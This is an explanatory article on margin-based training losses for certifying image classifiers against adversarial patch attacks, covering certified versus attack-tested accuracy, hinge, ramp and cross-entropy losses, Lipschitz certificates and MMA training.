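# Margin losses for certified robustness against patch attacks

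## What is a patch attack, and what does a certificate against it promise?

A patch attack makes an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing only the pixels in one small connected region of the image. The usual real-world example is a sticker on a traffic sign. A certified defence proves that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the predicted class, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is placed. Many of these proofs work only if the correct class scores higher than every other class by a large enough margin. A margin loss is a training objective that favours such a margin, so the choice of loss affects how many images can be certified.

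An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a number, called a class score, for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for good values of these weights using a loss, a function that is large when the scores for a labelled image favour a wrong class and small when they favour the right one. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many thousands of small steps. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases, and each step moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction, which works only where the slope of the loss isn't zero.

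### What the attacker may do

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They computed patches that anyone could print and place in any scene. When they put a sticker made for the class "toaster" on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Most research on adversarial images at the time considered attackers who could change every pixel, but only slightly. A patch attacker can change a small number of pixels by any amount.

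Let *x* be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, *p* the content of a patch, and *l* the region it covers. *A*(*x*, *p*, *l*) is the image made by pasting *p* over *x* at *l*. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) and *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021), which introduced the defence BagCert, both use this formulation. The attacker picks *l* from a set *L* of allowed regions and can fill it with any pixel values from 0 to 1. The attacker also knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and any preprocessing, and chooses *p* and *l* separately for each image.

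That last freedom makes the attacker stronger than one who must use a single printed sticker for all scenes. A proof against the stronger attacker also covers the sticker, as long as the sticker changes only pixels inside the region. The proof does not cover a sticker that casts a shadow on the rest of the sign, for example.

A defender can check every place where an attacker might put a patch, but not everything the patch might contain. A square patch of *n* by *n* pixels fits into an image of *m* by *m* pixels in (*m* − *n* + 1)² places. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible places. The patch consists of 75 colour values, usually with 256 levels each, which gives roughly 10¹⁸⁰ different patches for each place.

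The set *L* also determines which patch shapes the guarantee covers. A guarantee against squares extends to any shape that fits inside the square, as Chiang and colleagues point out, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. But a guarantee against 5-by-5 squares does not cover a strip 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, even though the strip has fewer pixels. Metzen and Yatsura therefore allow *L* to contain every rectangle with a given number of pixels. *CertMask* (2025), a certified defence, uses the customary patch sizes of 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

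### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. A defender wants to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images *x* for which the classifier outputs the correct class *y* on *A*(*x*, *p*, *l*) for every allowed *p* and *l*. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because a patch that reproduces the original pixels is allowed.

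Nobody can compute this number directly for a network of ordinary size, so researchers bound it from above and below. Empirical robust accuracy is the fraction of images that the classifier still labels correctly under actual attacks. It is an upper bound because an attack may miss a patch that would have worked. Certified accuracy is the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate. It is a lower bound because a proof may fail for a safe image.

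In a hypothetical set of 100 images, a classifier labels 90 correctly. An attack finds a working patch for 20 of those, leaving an empirical robust accuracy of 70%. The certification procedure certifies 55 images, all among the remaining 70, because no attack can succeed where a valid proof exists. For the other 15, both the attack and the proof failed. If a better attack would break eight of these and the other seven are safe, true robust accuracy is 62%, but the defender knows only that it is between 55% and 70%.

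The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be far too high. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with adversarial patches, then attacked it with 8-by-8-pixel patches, using more and more steps to improve each patch. The classifier's error under attack was 16.4% with 10 steps, 18.1% with 100 and 57.2% with 1,000. An evaluator who stopped at 100 steps would have reported a robust accuracy of about 82% for a classifier whose true figure is below 43%.

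Wide gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are still common. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used PatchCleanser, a certified defence that classifies copies of an image with parts masked out. The best network, trained on masked signs, reached 93.7% clean accuracy, 60.0% certified accuracy and 85.7% accuracy under attack. The same network with ordinary training had only 4.8% certified accuracy but 74.6% accuracy under attack. Both attack figures may overstate the real robustness, because the patches targeted the undefended network and not the defence around it, and a better-aimed attack might well do more damage. The study is also small, with 2,000 test images and one training run per setting.

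### Sound, but not complete

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a proof method sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Certificates against patches are sound, but most are not complete, so an image without a certificate may still be robust. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of certified robustness, notes that verifiers in general may fail to certify an input because a successful attack exists, or only because the method's bound is too loose to rule one out.

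Complete verification is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues recount, so no known algorithm does it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Practical verifiers therefore use incomplete methods, which need less computation. They calculate a cautious lower limit on the correct class's lead over each rival under any allowed attack, for example with interval bounds, which track the range that every value inside the network can reach. If the limit is above zero for every rival, no allowed attack can change the answer. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Looser limits leave a larger number of robust images without a certificate.

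A neural network verifier based on a correct proof can still have bugs in its code, and a bug can make it certify a network despite a known counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of test cases for finding such bugs.

A sound certificate covers one image and a single patch up to a maximum size, so it does not hold if an attacker adds a second patch. Researchers usually certify clean test images, but an image that reaches a deployed classifier may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case using the patched neighbours of an image *x*, which are all images *A*(*x*, *p*, *l*) with an allowed *p* and *l*. The clean image is also a neighbour of the patched one, because pasting the original pixels back over the patch restores it. If the defence is certified to give the same answer on an incoming image and all its neighbours, that answer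 must therefore match the one it would give on the unknown clean original.

Many defences cannot use this argument. Zhou and colleagues prove that existing masking defences never issue such a certificate for a patched image that fools the underlying classifier, even if the clean original had one. In that case the defence still returns the right answer, but the operator has no proof of it at the time. They report that their own method certifies 35.1% of ImageNet images in this harder sense, for patches 16 pixels wide. Unless a source states otherwise, certified accuracy means the easier sense, with the proof made on clean images.

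### Why attack tests were not enough

The early history of patch defences is the main argument for choosing a certified defence, despite these restrictions, over one that has only held up in tests.

By 2019, papers had reported good results for two preprocessing defences, which try to find and neutralise the patch before the classifier processes the image. Local Gradient Smoothing darkens areas where neighbouring pixel values change sharply, as they tend to inside adversarial patches. Digital Watermarking masks dense clusters of pixels to which the loss is unusually sensitive.

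Chiang and colleagues retested both on ImageNet, with the network models of the original evaluations and with patches in the corners only, which is a restriction in the defender's favour. They first ran a standard gradient attack that ignores the defence. Such an attack adjusts the pixels of the patch again and again in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and here the results came out close to the published ones. Then they repeated the attack with the preprocessing step included in the calculation of that direction, and with an approximation where the step has no usable gradient of its own. The accuracies under the two attacks were:

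| Patch size in pixels | Smoothing, defence ignored | Smoothing, defence included | Watermarking, defence ignored | Watermarking, defence included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The smallest of these patches covers about 2% of the image. Chiang and colleagues could largely reproduce the earlier numbers, so those were not measurement errors. But because the numbers came from a weak attack, they were only upper bounds on robustness, and readers had taken them for estimates.

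On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, the Digital Watermarking defence scored 59.3% under the attack that ignores it and only 45.3% on clean images. True robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, so the 59.3% had to be too high, and this could have raised suspicion without any new attack. Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes something, which is probably the patch on an attacked image but part of the object on a clean one. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 15.6%.

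Their own certified defence, the first against patches, reached a certified accuracy of 24.9% in the same setting. That was higher than the accuracy of either preprocessing defence under the stronger attack, and no later attack can lower the certified figure. But its clean accuracy was much lower than an undefended network's, at 33.9% compared with 66.5%.

Attack-tested defences have improved since, but the pattern persists. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences for networks that locate people in images, a different task from classification. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence again defeated many of them, including Local Gradient Smoothing, because an attacker can simply add smoothness to the patch's requirements. A newer defence called PAD largely withstood these attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute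 this to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to exploit. This result covers only present attacks, and the paper that introduced Local Gradient Smoothing had also reported that it withstood a standard attack on preprocessing steps that lack gradients.

In the same benchmark, however, PAD and several other uncertified methods protected detection clearly better than the two certified ones against patches made to fool only the detector, not the defence. Certified defences therefore lose some everyday performance, and much of the work on them tries to reduce that loss. The two certified methods' guarantees also depend on assumptions about the size and number of patches.

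### A count without a slope

Better training can raise certified accuracy, but gradient descent cannot maximize it directly. Each training image contributes 1 if it is both correctly classified and certified, and 0 otherwise. A very small change to one weight almost never changes any image's contribution, so the total stays the same and its gradient is zero. At the exceptional points where a contribution does change, the total jumps and has no gradient. Metzen and Yatsura face this problem when they turn BagCert's certificate into a loss, because the literal translation is 1 for an image that fails the condition and 0 for one that meets it.

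In the invented set of 100 images, 45 had no certificate. Some may have missed it narrowly and others by a lot, but each adds zero to the count, so the count doesn't show which images a small change in the weights could still certify. Training therefore needs a substitute that varies smoothly with the weights and improves as an image gets closer to its certificate. The obvious candidate is the score margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class.

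## What is a margin loss?

Let *s*(*c*) be the score that a classifier gives to class *c* for some image, and let *y* be the correct class. The score margin is

*m* = *s*(*y*) − max *s*(*c*), where the maximum runs over all classes *c* other than *y*.

From here on, *m* stands for the margin rather than the width of an image. The margin is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. A margin loss is a training loss that depends on *m* and penalises correct answers whose margin is too small.

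### Score margin and input-space margin

Researchers also use the word "margin" for a distance between images. The input-space margin of an image is its distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Two classifiers can have the same input-space margin but different score margins. For example, suppose two classifiers each choose between classes A and B for an image with a single pixel of brightness *x*. In the first, A's score exceeds B's by *x* − 0.5. In the second, it exceeds B's by 10(*x* − 0.5). At *x* = 0.6, the score margins for class A are 0.1 and 1. But both classifiers switch to B just below *x* = 0.5, so the input-space margin is 0.1 in both cases.

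A large score margin guarantees a large input-space margin only if there is a limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how fast the scores can change from one image to the next. The next section covers Lipschitz bounds. Even a small patch can move an image far by the usual measures of distance, so a certificate against patches instead needs a bound on how far *m* can fall when the pixels in one small region change arbitrarily.

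### From counting errors to the hinge loss

The error rate of a classifier is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss is 1 when the margin *m* is negative and 0 when *m* is positive. Like the count of certified images, it has no usable slope, so training minimises a surrogate loss, a function that stands in for the quantity of interest.

The hinge loss is the classic surrogate for two classes. A two-class classifier needs only one score *f*, whose sign gives the answer. If the label *t* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, then *t* × *f* is positive for right answers, and the hinge loss is

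max(0, 1 − *t* × *f*).

The hinge loss falls in a straight line as *t* × *f* grows, reaches zero at *t* × *f* = 1 and stays there. A correct prediction with *t* × *f* = 0.3 still has a loss of 0.7. The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, a family of classifiers from the 1990s that look for the boundary between two classes farthest from the training examples.

Most early methods for several classes split the task into many two-class problems. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, instead generalised the margin itself, so that they could train one classifier for all classes directly. Their loss is the hinge applied to the score margin:

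max(0, *M* − *m*).

Crammer and Singer's version has *M* = 1, but any positive target works. If *M* were 0, a classifier could reach a loss of zero by giving every class the same score for every image. With a positive *M*, every wrong answer has a loss of at least *M*, so the error rate is at most the average hinge loss divided by *M*. Similarly, if a certificate's proof needs a margin above some threshold τ, and *M* is larger than τ, then the share of images that miss the threshold is at most the average hinge loss divided by *M* − τ.

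A single image with a very negative margin can have a huge hinge loss. The ramp loss prevents this with a cap:

min(1, max(0, 1 − *m*/ρ)).

Zhong (2025) calls this loss the ρ-margin loss in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*. When ρ = *M*, it is the hinge loss divided by *M* and capped at 1, so a mistake of any size has the same loss as a tie.

### Cross-entropy as a soft margin loss

Cross-entropy doesn't look like a margin loss, but it is a close relative. The probability that it assigns to a class is the exponential of that class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so the loss is

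−log( exp *s*(*y*) / Σ exp *s*(*c*) ).

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp *s*(*y*) leaves only differences of scores. Let *m*(*c*) = *s*(*y*) − *s*(*c*) be the lead of the correct class over one wrong class *c*. Then cross-entropy equals

log( 1 + Σ exp(−*m*(*c*)) ), where the sum now runs over the wrong classes only.

The score margin *m* is the smallest of these leads and contributes the largest term to the sum. With *K* classes, cross-entropy lies between log(1 + exp(−*m*)) and log(1 + (*K* − 1) exp(−*m*)). The loss is therefore small when *m* is large, and it grows roughly in proportion to −*m* when *m* is very negative, much as the hinge loss does.

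The loss is "soft" in two ways. First, every wrong class counts, not just the strongest one, although the weak ones count for little. Second, no lead is large enough to bring the loss to zero, because an exponential is always positive and so the logarithm is always of a number above 1.

### One sign, three sets of scores

Suppose a classifier sorts traffic signs into three classes, "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and the image shows a stop sign. The table gives the losses for three sets of scores, with *M* = ρ = 1. Each gradient lists how fast the loss rises with each class's score, in the order above.

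| | Wrong | Narrowly right | Clearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1.5, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Score margin *m* | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0-1 loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge loss | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hinge gradient | −1, +1, 0 | −1, +1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ramp loss | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ramp gradient | 0, 0, 0 | −1, +1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.408 | 0.555 | 0.066 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | −0.755, +0.665, +0.090 | −0.426, +0.348, +0.078 | −0.064, +0.047, +0.017 |

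Training raises scores with negative entries and lowers scores with positive entries. A score with a zero entry does not affect how the weights change for this image.

While the margin is below the target, the hinge gradient is −1 for the correct class and +1 for its strongest rival, here "yield". The gradient for "speed limit" is zero, because a small change in its score would not change *m*. The gradient is as large for the narrowly correct prediction as for the wrong one. Once the margin passes the target, the gradient is zero for every class, and the image stops influencing training until its margin falls below the target again.

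For cross-entropy, the gradient's entry for each wrong class is that class's probability, and its entry for the correct class is that class's probability minus 1. Every class therefore gets a nonzero gradient on every image. For the narrowly right answer, the gradient on the correct class has size 0.426, compared with 1 for the hinge. The clearly right answer still produces a small gradient, so training keeps adjusting the model for an image whose margin is already three times the target.

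The ramp loss has no gradient on images the network misclassifies. This is a serious drawback in practice, because an untrained network with ten classes gets about nine in ten training images wrong, and those images would at first contribute nothing to training.

### Doubling every score

Suppose we double all the scores of the narrowly right answer, from 2, 1.5 and 0 to 4, 3 and 0. The classifier still answers "stop", but the margin grows from 0.5 to 1, the hinge loss drops from 0.5 to zero, and the cross-entropy drops from 0.555 to 0.327. In most networks the last layer computes the scores as weighted sums, so doubling that layer's weights doubles the scores for every image. The predicted labels stay the same, so the input-space margins do too, and the classifier is no more robust than before.

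A network that labels all its training images correctly can thus bring the hinge loss to zero for any target *M* just by scaling up its scores. (Doubling the scores increases the hinge loss on wrong answers, from 2 to 3 in the first column of the table.) The value of *M* is therefore meaningful only when the scale of the scores is fixed.

Support vector machines fix this problem by penalising large weights. They minimise half the squared length of the weights plus a constant times the total loss (Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel, 2016, *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*). In a two-class linear classifier, *f* is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with a weight vector *w* of length ‖*w*‖, and the distance from an image to the boundary is |*f*|/‖*w*‖. An image that meets the target of 1 is therefore at least 1/‖*w*‖ from the boundary, and this minimum distance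 grows as the weights shrink. In this case the score margin and the input-space margin differ only by the known factor ‖*w*‖. The link is much looser in a deep network, because the scores pass through many layers and can change at different rates in different parts of the input space.

The other solution is to use bounded scores. A count of votes can't exceed the number of voters, so a lead of 20% of all votes means the same thing in every network with the same number of voters. BagCert's loss uses bounded scores, and its target *M* is a fraction of the votes.

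If the scale is bounded, the target margin ρ may be out of reach. Zhong's guarantee for the ramp loss, which limits the error rate in terms of the loss, includes a factor that accounts for this. For linear classifiers whose constant terms lie between −*B* and *B*, the guarantee is at full strength when ρ is at most 2*B* and half as strong when ρ is 4*B*.

### When no class has a probability above one half

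So far the correct label was certain, but a blurred photograph may fit several labels. Suppose that among all signs that would produce the same blurred image, 40% are of class A, 30% of class B and 30% of class C. The best answer is A, even though it is wrong 60% of the time. The Bayes classifier always picks the most probable class in this way. A surrogate loss is consistent if, with enough data and no restriction on the scores, making its expected value approach its minimum also makes the error rate approach that of the Bayes classifier.

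Consistency is easy to achieve for two classes. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, recount the known result that a convex loss is consistent if it has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero. A convex function is one whose graph never lies above the straight line between two of its points. The hinge loss, whose slope at zero is −1, and cross-entropy both meet this condition.

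With three or more classes, Crammer and Singer's hinge fails. *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) credits Zhang with showing this in 2004. The proof takes only a few lines. Let *M* = 1, let *g* be the lead of the top-scoring class over the second, and let *p* be the probability that the top-scoring class is the true one. If it is, *m* = *g* and the loss is at least 1 − *g*. If some other class is the true one, it trails by at least *g*, and the loss is at least 1 + *g*. The expected loss is therefore at least

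*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) = 1 + (1 − 2*p*)*g*.

If every class has a probability below one half, then 1 − 2*p* is positive whichever class scores highest, so any lead raises the expected loss above 1. Giving all classes the same score yields a loss of exactly 1. A tie therefore minimizes the expected hinge loss on the blurred image, and the classifier has to guess.

Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) notes that the true class probabilities minimise the expected cross-entropy. On the blurred image, the minimum gives A a lead of log(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, over B and C, which is small but enough to produce the right answer.

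Doğan and colleagues show the failure in an experiment. They placed points on a circle and divided it into three sectors, one for each class, so that a linear classifier could classify every point correctly. Then they replaced 90% of the labels with random ones, which left the correct class with a probability of 40% and the others with 30% each. After training on 500 such points, the Crammer-Singer machine gave random predictions at every strength of the weight penalty they tried. They also prove that no rule for setting this strength based on the amount of data makes the machine consistent in general.

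The objection matters for noisy labels and for images that are ambiguous among many classes, but much less for the benchmarks on which researchers certify patch defences. Most people would agree on the label of a clear photograph of a stop sign, so one class has a probability far above one half. In that case the hinge leads to the right answer, as *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (2020) recounts, again from Zhang's work. The calculation above shows why. With *p* = 0.6, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.8 when the most probable class leads by 1 and the rest tie. A benchmark with a thousand classes may contain a fair number of exceptions, such as a photograph of a distant dog that could be any of several breeds.

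Where the objection applies, one response is to let the classifier abstain. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) adds an "I don't know" answer to the Crammer-Singer loss. With enough data, the classifier is right wherever one class has a probability above one half and abstains elsewhere. The failure is fairly mild for certified accuracy, because an image on which the best available lead is tiny would probably not have received a certificate under any loss. The guesses do lower clean accuracy.

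Another response is to change the loss. Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, proposed capping the hinge loss for large errors, which is the idea behind the ramp loss. On the blurred image, with ρ = 1, a tie has an expected ramp loss of 1. A lead of 1 for class A has a loss of 0 in the 40% of cases where A is true and 1 in the other 60%, so the right answer has a lower expected loss, 0.6, than a tie.

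Zhong turns this contrast into theorems that relate a classifier's excess error to its excess loss. The excess error is how far the classifier's error rate lies above the best that its family of classifiers can reach, and the excess loss is the same gap for the surrogate loss. For a convex, non-increasing function of the score margin and more than two classes, no guarantee that holds for all data can bound the excess error below one half, even when the excess loss is zero. For the ramp, the excess error is never larger than the excess loss when the scores are unrestricted. This is a strong theoretical case for the ramp, but it assumes that training finds a low ramp loss, which is hard because the ramp has no gradient on wrong answers.

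The most convincing reply, at least for well-labelled images, is that consistency may be the wrong requirement. Consistency describes what happens when the scores can be any function of the image, but a real classifier has a fixed architecture. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, constructed data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Training with the inconsistent Crammer-Singer loss brought the error to zero, and training with a consistent loss did not. Zhong proves more generally that the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss if some classifier in the family labels everything correctly and multiplying any classifier's scores by a constant gives another classifier in the family.

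Doğan and colleagues found the same on their circle. With clean labels, the Crammer-Singer machine excelled, while a machine using Lee, Lin and Wahba's consistent loss failed. The gap also appeared on real data when they restricted all machines to linear classifiers. On a letter-recognition task, the Crammer-Singer machine got 76.6% right and the consistent one 12.8%. Doğan and colleagues recommend a different loss, Weston and Watkins's hinge, which adds up max(0, 1 − *m*(*c*)/2) over all wrong classes instead of using only the strongest rival. It is also inconsistent, yet it was the only one of nine that coped with both the clean and the noisy circle.

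### Consistency under attack

An attacker makes the theory harder. The natural loss for robust training is the surrogate's worst value over all images the attacker can produce, and the natural target is the error rate under the worst attack. Zhong shows that when attackers may move an image by a limited distance, convex losses give no useful guarantee linking the loss to the target, even with two classes. This result covers the hinge and cross-entropy, which for two classes is the convex function log(1 + exp(−*m*)). The ramp again has a guarantee, but its strength now depends on how large a margin the classifiers can keep over all images the attacker can produce.

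It is less clear how much this should worry anyone who trains with cross-entropy or a hinge loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) points out that the standard counterexample is fairly atypical. In it, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, whose radius equals the distance the attacker may move an image, so the image carries no information about its label. The paper builds on results that tie the consistency of such losses to whether the best robust classifier is essentially unique, and derives guarantees for classification under attack.

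Zhong also proposes a variant of cross-entropy with an added smooth term that does have a guarantee under attack. In tests on CIFAR-10 and two similar image sets, models trained with it were more accurate on both attacked and clean images than models trained with TRADES, a widely used robust training method. All of this work assumes attackers who change the whole image by a small amount, so the theorems don't directly apply to patches.

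## How does training for a margin change robustness?

Training can give a classifier large score margins without making it more robust, because the margin may still fall steeply when the image changes slightly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ten years of work on networks that limit this slope, gives an example using a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network gave the correct class a margin of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of only about 0.07 towards the nearest rival class reduced the margin to zero. A network with a limited slope provably kept its answer up to a distance of about 0.24.

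The distance here is Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. Researchers usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at distances of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At 36/255, an attacker could change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values in the image by about two thirds of a level each.

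### From a margin to a certified radius

Let *S*(*x*) be the list of all class scores for an image *x*. The scores are *L*-Lipschitz if, for every pair of images *x* and *x*′,

‖*S*(*x*′) − *S*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L* × ‖*x*′ − *x*‖,

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. The smallest *L* that works is the Lipschitz constant. It limits how fast the scores can change anywhere, not just near one image.

Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, and as a result the correct class's score falls by *a* while a rival's score rises by *b*. The correct class's lead over that rival shrinks by *a* + *b*. The Lipschitz condition implies that *a*² + *b*² is at most (*Ld*)², because the squared changes of all the scores together cannot exceed that. For any two numbers, (*a* + *b*)² is at most 2(*a*² + *b*²), so the lead shrinks by at most √2 × *Ld*. Before the attack, the lead over every rival was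 at least the score margin *m*. No rival can catch up as long as

*d* < *m* / (*L*√2).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. In the stop sign example, the narrowly right answer had scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, so *m* = 0.5. If *L* = 1, the certified radius is about 0.354, which is enough for a certificate at 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424). If *L* = 10, the radius is 0.035, which is too small for any of the three. Doubling all the scores doubles both *m* and *L*, so the radius doesn't change. In the CIFAR-10 photograph above, the slope-limited network had *L* = 1, so a radius of 0.24 corresponds to a margin of about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ordinary network's margin.

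Most networks have a finite *L*, although Brau and colleagues note that standard attention layers, the core of transformers, do not. Computing *L* exactly is NP-hard. The product of all the layers' constants is an easy upper bound, but it is usually far too large to be useful. For example, if each of twenty layers can double a distance, the bound is more than a million. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore force every layer to have a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. For a layer that computes weighted sums, this means choosing weights that never lengthen the difference between two inputs.

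The bound must also be correct for the certificate to hold. Some programs estimate a layer's constant with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early yields an *L* that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial images within that distance.

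A margin loss can therefore produce certificates only when combined with a proven bound on how fast, or how far, an attacker can move the scores.

### MMA training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, instead trained networks to have a large input-space margin. Let *d*(*x*) be this margin. MMA (max-margin adversarial) training aims to minimise

Σ max(0, *d*_max − *d*(*x*)) + β × Σ *J*(*x*).

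The first sum runs over the training images that the network currently gets right, and the second over those it gets wrong. *J* is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and β sets its weight. The first sum has the form of a hinge loss but uses a distance instead of the score margin, so rescaling the scores does not affect it. An image whose distance reaches the cap *d*_max no longer contributes to this sum.

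Increasing *d*(*x*) by gradient descent requires knowing how it changes with the weights, but a deep network has no formula for *d*(*x*). Ding and colleagues prove that training can increase *d*(*x*) without one. At the nearest image where the classifier stops being right, the correct class ties with another class. A suitable small step that lowers the loss at this image gives the correct class the highest score there, so the boundary moves away from *x* and *d*(*x*) grows.

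At every step, training has to find the nearest adversarial example for each correctly classified image. Finding it exactly is intractable, so Ding and colleagues approximate it. They run a standard gradient attack, then search along the direction it found for the point where the correct class no longer has the highest score. If the estimated distance to that point is below *d*_max, training lowers the cross-entropy there. They also include the cross-entropy on clean images, with a weight of one third. Without this clean-image term, the loss became so flat around the images that the attack worked poorly.

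MMA training gives no proof of robustness because it relies on an attack to find adversarial images. The attack may miss the closest one and overestimate the distance to it, and the original image may then drop out of training too early. The evaluation has the same limitation. Ding and colleagues ran up to 320 attacks on each CIFAR-10 test image, but the resulting accuracies are only upper bounds on robustness.

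MMA training left fewer images with very small margins than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image that an attack finds within a fixed distance ε. If ε is larger than an image's current margin, lowering that loss doesn't necessarily enlarge the margin. Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that 37.8% ended up with margins below 0.05 under adversarial training with ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA training with a cap of 3.

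MMA training was also less sensitive to its cap than adversarial training was to ε. In another experiment, the attacker could change every colour value by at most 8/255. MMA networks with caps of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255 had accuracies under attack of 43.4%, 46.9% and 47.2%, and clean accuracies of 88.6%, 86.6% and 84.4%. Adversarial training did about as well under attack with ε = 8/255 and 16/255, but its clean accuracy fell from 85.1% at the smaller value to 68.9% at the larger, and training failed completely at 24/255. TRADES had the highest accuracy under attack, 52.9%, and a clean accuracy of 84.9%, although the MMA network with the largest cap was slightly more accurate than TRADES against attacks twice as large.

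Other methods estimate the distance differently. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe a loss by Elsayed and colleagues that divides the correct class's lead over a rival by the slope of that lead at the image:

*d*(*x*) ≈ (*s*(*y*) − *s*(*c*)) / ‖gradient of *s*(*y*) − *s*(*c*) with respect to the pixels‖.

This estimate is exact for a linear classifier. In a deep network, the slope may be much steeper a short distance from the image, and then the true distance is smaller than the estimate. Dividing the margin by the steepest slope anywhere would turn the estimate into a certificate. The Lipschitz certificate divides by *L*√2, an upper bound on that slope.

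Xu and colleagues' DyART finds the boundary with a stronger attack that takes more compute. It gives much more weight to images with small margins, because enlarging one image's margin can shrink another's. Brooks and colleagues report that DyART improved on both MMA and TRADES on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks also measure accuracy under attack, so the result doesn't show whether DyART improves certificates.

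Ding and colleagues objected that Lipschitz constraints, when enforced everywhere, are often so strict that they harm accuracy. At the time, no such method had achieved strong robustness. Lipschitz networks have since improved a lot, partly because of the losses used to train them, but they still lose some clean accuracy.

### Offset and temperature

In a network with *L* = 1, an image is certified at radius ε if its margin is larger than √2 × ε. This threshold is about 0.20 for ε = 36/255, 0.40 for 72/255 and 0.60 for 108/255. Brau and colleagues warn that if the training loss doesn't account for these margins, the certified radii may be correct but close to zero.

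The hinge loss with a target of *L*√2 × ε fits the purpose directly, and several papers on Lipschitz networks use it. A common alternative is cross-entropy with two extra constants, an offset ξ and a temperature *T*. During training, the offset is subtracted from the correct class's score, and then all scores are divided by *T*. In terms of the leads *m*(*c*) of the correct class over each wrong class, the loss is

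*T* × log( 1 + Σ exp((ξ − *m*(*c*))/*T*) ).

The correct class's lead, *m*, must exceed the offset ξ before the loss becomes small. Brau and colleagues give *L*√2 × ε as a typical value of ξ. The temperature *T* determines how abruptly the loss levels off beyond that point. As *T* approaches zero, the loss approaches max(0, ξ − *m*), which is the hinge loss with target ξ. At higher temperatures, even images with *m* well above ξ contribute a noticeable gradient.

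The stop sign that was narrowly classified correctly, with leads of 0.5 and 2, has a loss of 0.0007 at *T* = 0.1 without an offset, so training would hardly increase its margin further. With an offset of 0.6, which corresponds to a radius of 108/255, the loss is 0.13 and training continues to enlarge the margin.

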